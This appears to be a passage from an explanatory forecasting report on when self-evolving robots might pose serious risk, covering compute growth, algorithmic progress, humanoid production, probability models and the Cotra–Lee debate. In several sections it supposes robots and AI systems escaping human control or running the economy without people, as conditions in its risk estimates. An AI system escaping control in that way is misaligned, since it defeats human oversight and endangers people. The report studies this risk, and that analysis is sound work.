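If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will increase about 3,000-fold over the five years to the end of 2031. That would be enough for a project that needs 1,000 times as much as today's largest runs, but not for one that needs a million times as much. Epoch AI thinks the main trends are likely to continue through 2030, but several limits could slow them earlier.

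Money is the most obvious limit on this growth. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would bring the bill to about $41 trillion, roughly a third of what the world economy now produces in a year, so the growth will have to slow well before then.

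The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world total because others own much of the world's AI computing. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects these companies' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of that computing.

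Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and Epoch AI estimates that the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

Electricity and construction set a different kind of limit. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes, takes around two years to build. One that isn't under construction by late 2029 probably won't be running by the end of 2031.

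| What happens to growth | Growth per year | Years per factor of ten | Factors of ten gained in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues at the rate since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Budgets stop growing and only chips improve | 1.5 times | 5.8 | 0.9 |

If training grew only as fast as chip sales, the gap for repeating evolution would take 30 to 63 years to close. A university laboratory with a fixed budget can also expect roughly what the last row shows.

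### Gains in method are much harder to measure

A better method lowers R because it needs less computing for the same result. Most published estimates of how fast this happens are for language models, and several put the improvement at threefold or fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, although it measures the cost of running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists that figure with two others, which imply that the computing needed halves every six to eight months.

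The agreement may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that reviews the evidence, reports published estimates of algorithmic progress with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher rate, but it measures how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model already had, which may be easier than reaching that ability first.

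If computing grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, each factor of ten takes about seven months. If methods improve fiftyfold, the formula gives as little as five years until computers are ready to repeat biological evolution. That result is a good reason to distrust the formula here. A better method of repeating evolution skips some of it, and Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings of 5 to 25 factors of ten already include such shortcuts. Subtracting those savings and then adding yearly gains in method would count many of the same improvements twice.

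The gains in language models may not carry over to robots. Much of the improvement seems to come from better training data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing. A robot with a new body has no expert to imitate unless somebody has already trained one with a similar body.

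The gain from a better design also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older kind of network. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending that trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though that is far larger than any run in the experiment.

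If this pattern is right, robot projects benefit less from new methods than the largest language models do, because robot projects train with much less computing. Some apparent progress in method also comes from using an old invention on a bigger computer, so slower growth in computing would slow the gains in method as well. Fifteenfold growth is therefore an unreliable basis for any date, and it could as easily be too low as too high.

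### Robots already leave computing unused

Robotics offers a fairly direct test of whether spare hardware brings capable machines closer. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest models for robots that handle objects were typically trained with about 1 per cent as much computing as leading language models. That left room for a hundredfold increase on existing hardware, equivalent to nearly three years of growth in training computing.

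The gap isn't closing quickly. On Epoch AI's trend line, the computing used to train robot models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, slightly slower than for language models. The figure of 1 per cent also overstates the computing devoted to robots, because it includes the training of any language or image model that a robot's controller builds on. Among the models for which Epoch AI could count robot-specific training separately, the largest effort used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out both the computing used for simulation and the systems whose makers published too little to allow an estimate.

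Many of the best robot models come from companies that also train the largest language models, so these companies could presumably use more computing if it helped. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of robot data and the limits of robot hardware hold the models back. A separate Epoch AI review reports that the main bottleneck is getting robots to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. The unused computing has not made the estimated date earlier so far, but if someone solves that problem, it could suddenly speed up progress, as the overhang argument predicts.

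### The last condition sets the date

Serious risk from self-evolving robots seems to require at least four conditions: enough computing power, capable bodies, the ability to reproduce physically, and the ability to escape human control. If all four are necessary, the risk begins when the last one is met.

In an invented example, computing is sufficient in 2029, bodies are good enough in 2032, robots could escape control in 2035, and they can reproduce in 2045. Serious risk begins in 2045, when the last of these conditions is met, so spare hardware that made computing sufficient in 2027 wouldn't change the date. If computing weren't due to be sufficient until 2050, spare hardware equal to ten years of growth would bring that forward to 2040. But serious risk would begin only five years earlier, in 2045, because robots couldn't reproduce before then.

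The number of robot bodies may not be a limit for long. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They doubt that such fast growth from a tiny base will last, so they also worked out how many humanoids factories and suppliers could produce if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million.

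The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to lift a limb. Suppliers now make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Electronics are less of a problem, since factories already produce billions of cameras and tens of billions of small sensors.

All of this production would happen in factories run by people, and Denain and Rivière mostly leave aside robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth in physical industry would start later than growth in AI and would at first be slower. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that a doubling would take around a year. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* estimates from the cost of tools and labour that a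 machinist would take about a year to build another machine shop.

A thousand robots that doubled every year would take ten years to reach a million. If the first such population appeared at the end of 2028, there would be only 8,000 robots by the end of 2031. That is much slower than the four-hour doubling in the storeroom example, where people had already made all the parts. Both estimates are rough, but if doubling takes anything like a year, the near term is too short for robots to become numerous by reproducing alone.

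### How much computing changes the odds

Instead of dates, people can give each condition a probability of being met by the end of 2031. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, the chance of meeting all four is the product of the four probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, and only the first changes from row to row.

| View of computing | Enough computing | Capable bodies | Physical reproduction | Escape from control | All four |
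|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably enough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| Certainly enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Probably too little | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Someone who thought computing was 90 per cent likely to be sufficient, and then became certain of it, would raise their overall estimate by a ninth, from 0.9 to 1 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent would multiply their estimate by ten. Finding spare hardware should therefore alarm mainly people who were relying on weak computers to keep the risk low.

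The multipliers don't depend on the other three numbers, but the resulting risk does. If reproduction were necessary and robots had no chance of it, no amount of computing would create a risk. If the other three numbers were each 0.9, raising the computing number from 0.1 to 1 would increase the risk from 7 to 73 per cent. So the dispute over computing matters most to someone who thinks robots are nearly ready in every other respect.

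### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The table keeps the other three probabilities fixed when computing power changes, which is unrealistic. More computing power lets people simulate more robot bodies, train better controllers and test more ways around a safety measure. It also helps them find better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances in AI methods needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

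Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used the evolution anchor, describes a stronger connection in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She thinks AI systems may be only a couple of years from being able to continue AI research without people, even if they did it badly. About two years after that, she thinks, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the humans would, and within another year people would only get in the way. She thinks the resulting systems would learn quickly enough to operate robots, mines and chip factories. If so, automating AI research would make all the later conditions more likely together.

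Another example with invented numbers shows how much such a link could matter. In it, computing is sufficient and AI systems have a one-in-five chance of taking over most engineering by 2031.

| Future | Chance of this future | Capable bodies | Physical reproduction | Escape from control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most engineering | 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 16.2% |
| People still do it | 80% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

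Averaged over the two futures, the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, as in the earlier table, and multiplying them gives 1 per cent. But the true chance in this example is 20 per cent of 16.2 per cent plus 80 per cent of 0.2 per cent, or 3.4 per cent. Multiplying the averages misses most of the risk because the bad outcomes occur together in the same future. If spare hardware doubled the chance of that future to 40 per cent, the total would rise to 6.6 per cent. Spare hardware can therefore raise the estimate a good deal, even for someone who already thinks there is enough computing power to run a robot.

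Long lists of conditions can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose someone splits "physical reproduction" into four steps (making motors, making batteries, making processors and assembling the robot) and gives each an even chance. Multiplying those chances gives about 6 per cent. Adding two more steps at even odds lowers the result to 1.6 per cent, although nothing about robots has changed. A machine that has managed the first three steps is probably good at manufacturing, so the later steps should be given much higher probabilities than they would get on their own.

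The list may also include a condition that isn't needed, that the robots can reproduce. Factories run by people could supply millions of robots, and an army might buy them to cause harm. Dropping that condition from the first table raises the middle row from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, if nothing else changes. Other estimates in the row probably would change, though, because robots that can't make spare parts would have more trouble staying out of human control for long.

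AI systems that do engineering might also make evolution unnecessary. A system with enough knowledge of motors and materials could design a good robot directly and check it with a few simulations, without the computing power needed to test millions of failed designs. Some of the danger discussed here would then come from robots that hadn't evolved, so a low risk estimate for self-evolving robots doesn't mean the risk from robots in general is low.

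Finally, the formula assumes that g stays constant, but g could rise every year if AI systems speed up AI research. If g stayed at 1.2 factors of ten a year, a gap of 12 factors of ten would take ten years to close. If g started there and doubled annually, the gap would take only about three and a half years to close. This acceleration could sustain itself only if each increase in research effort produced enough extra progress, and the estimates Epoch AI reviews fall on both sides of that threshold. A shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it.

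### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below cover robots' abilities, the number of robots, or AI that could survive without people. Each relates to a condition for serious harm from self-evolving robots by 2031, but none predicts whether that harm will occur.

Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, has a series of robotics questions written with Epoch AI. The list of questions posted there by the user exmateriae showed these estimates in October 2026.

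| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can they build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
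| Will any armed forces deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |

Assembling a personal computer from bought components is the most relevant task, because it is much like assembling a robot from ready-made modules. These forecasters expect robots to be able to assemble a computer in the near term, but none of the questions covers making the components. The groups of forecasters are also small, so a few people changing their minds could move a date by a year or more.

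In the one prediction market that does mention reproduction, *Will a self-replicating space probe capable of exploring and utilizing resources*, traders put the chance of such a probe being created before 2040 at 8 per cent. They had staked very little play money, though, and a space probe that mines its own materials is a much harder project than a robot that gets its supplies from a warehouse. Banks have also made forecasts, such as Morgan Stanley's of more than a billion humanoids by 2050, which IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* quotes with some scepticism. These forecasts estimate the size of a market and don't address who would control the machines.

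The closest published forecasts come from *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in which Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI systems and their robots could keep going and multiply if every human died. The machines would have to run power stations, mine raw materials and make their own chips. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

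Replacing the whole economy is a stricter test than posing a serious risk, since robots could do enormous harm long before they could do that, and Cotra herself calls it a late milestone. But the machines wouldn't have to evolve to meet it, which makes it looser in that respect. Neither of them gives a figure for 2031.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does, and expects companies to automate chip production because it would pay. Lee points to hands that can't match human touch, motors that wear out, and the practical knowledge of factory workers, which nobody has written down. After seeing small delivery robots work well on a university campus, he expected them to spread quickly, but six years later they still weren't everywhere.

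Lee and Cotra were asked what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Lee named the number of humanoids, their abilities, their cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra named better robot hands, progress in general-purpose robot programs, and the number of people it takes to keep AI systems running, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today. Neither mentioned the amount of computing power.
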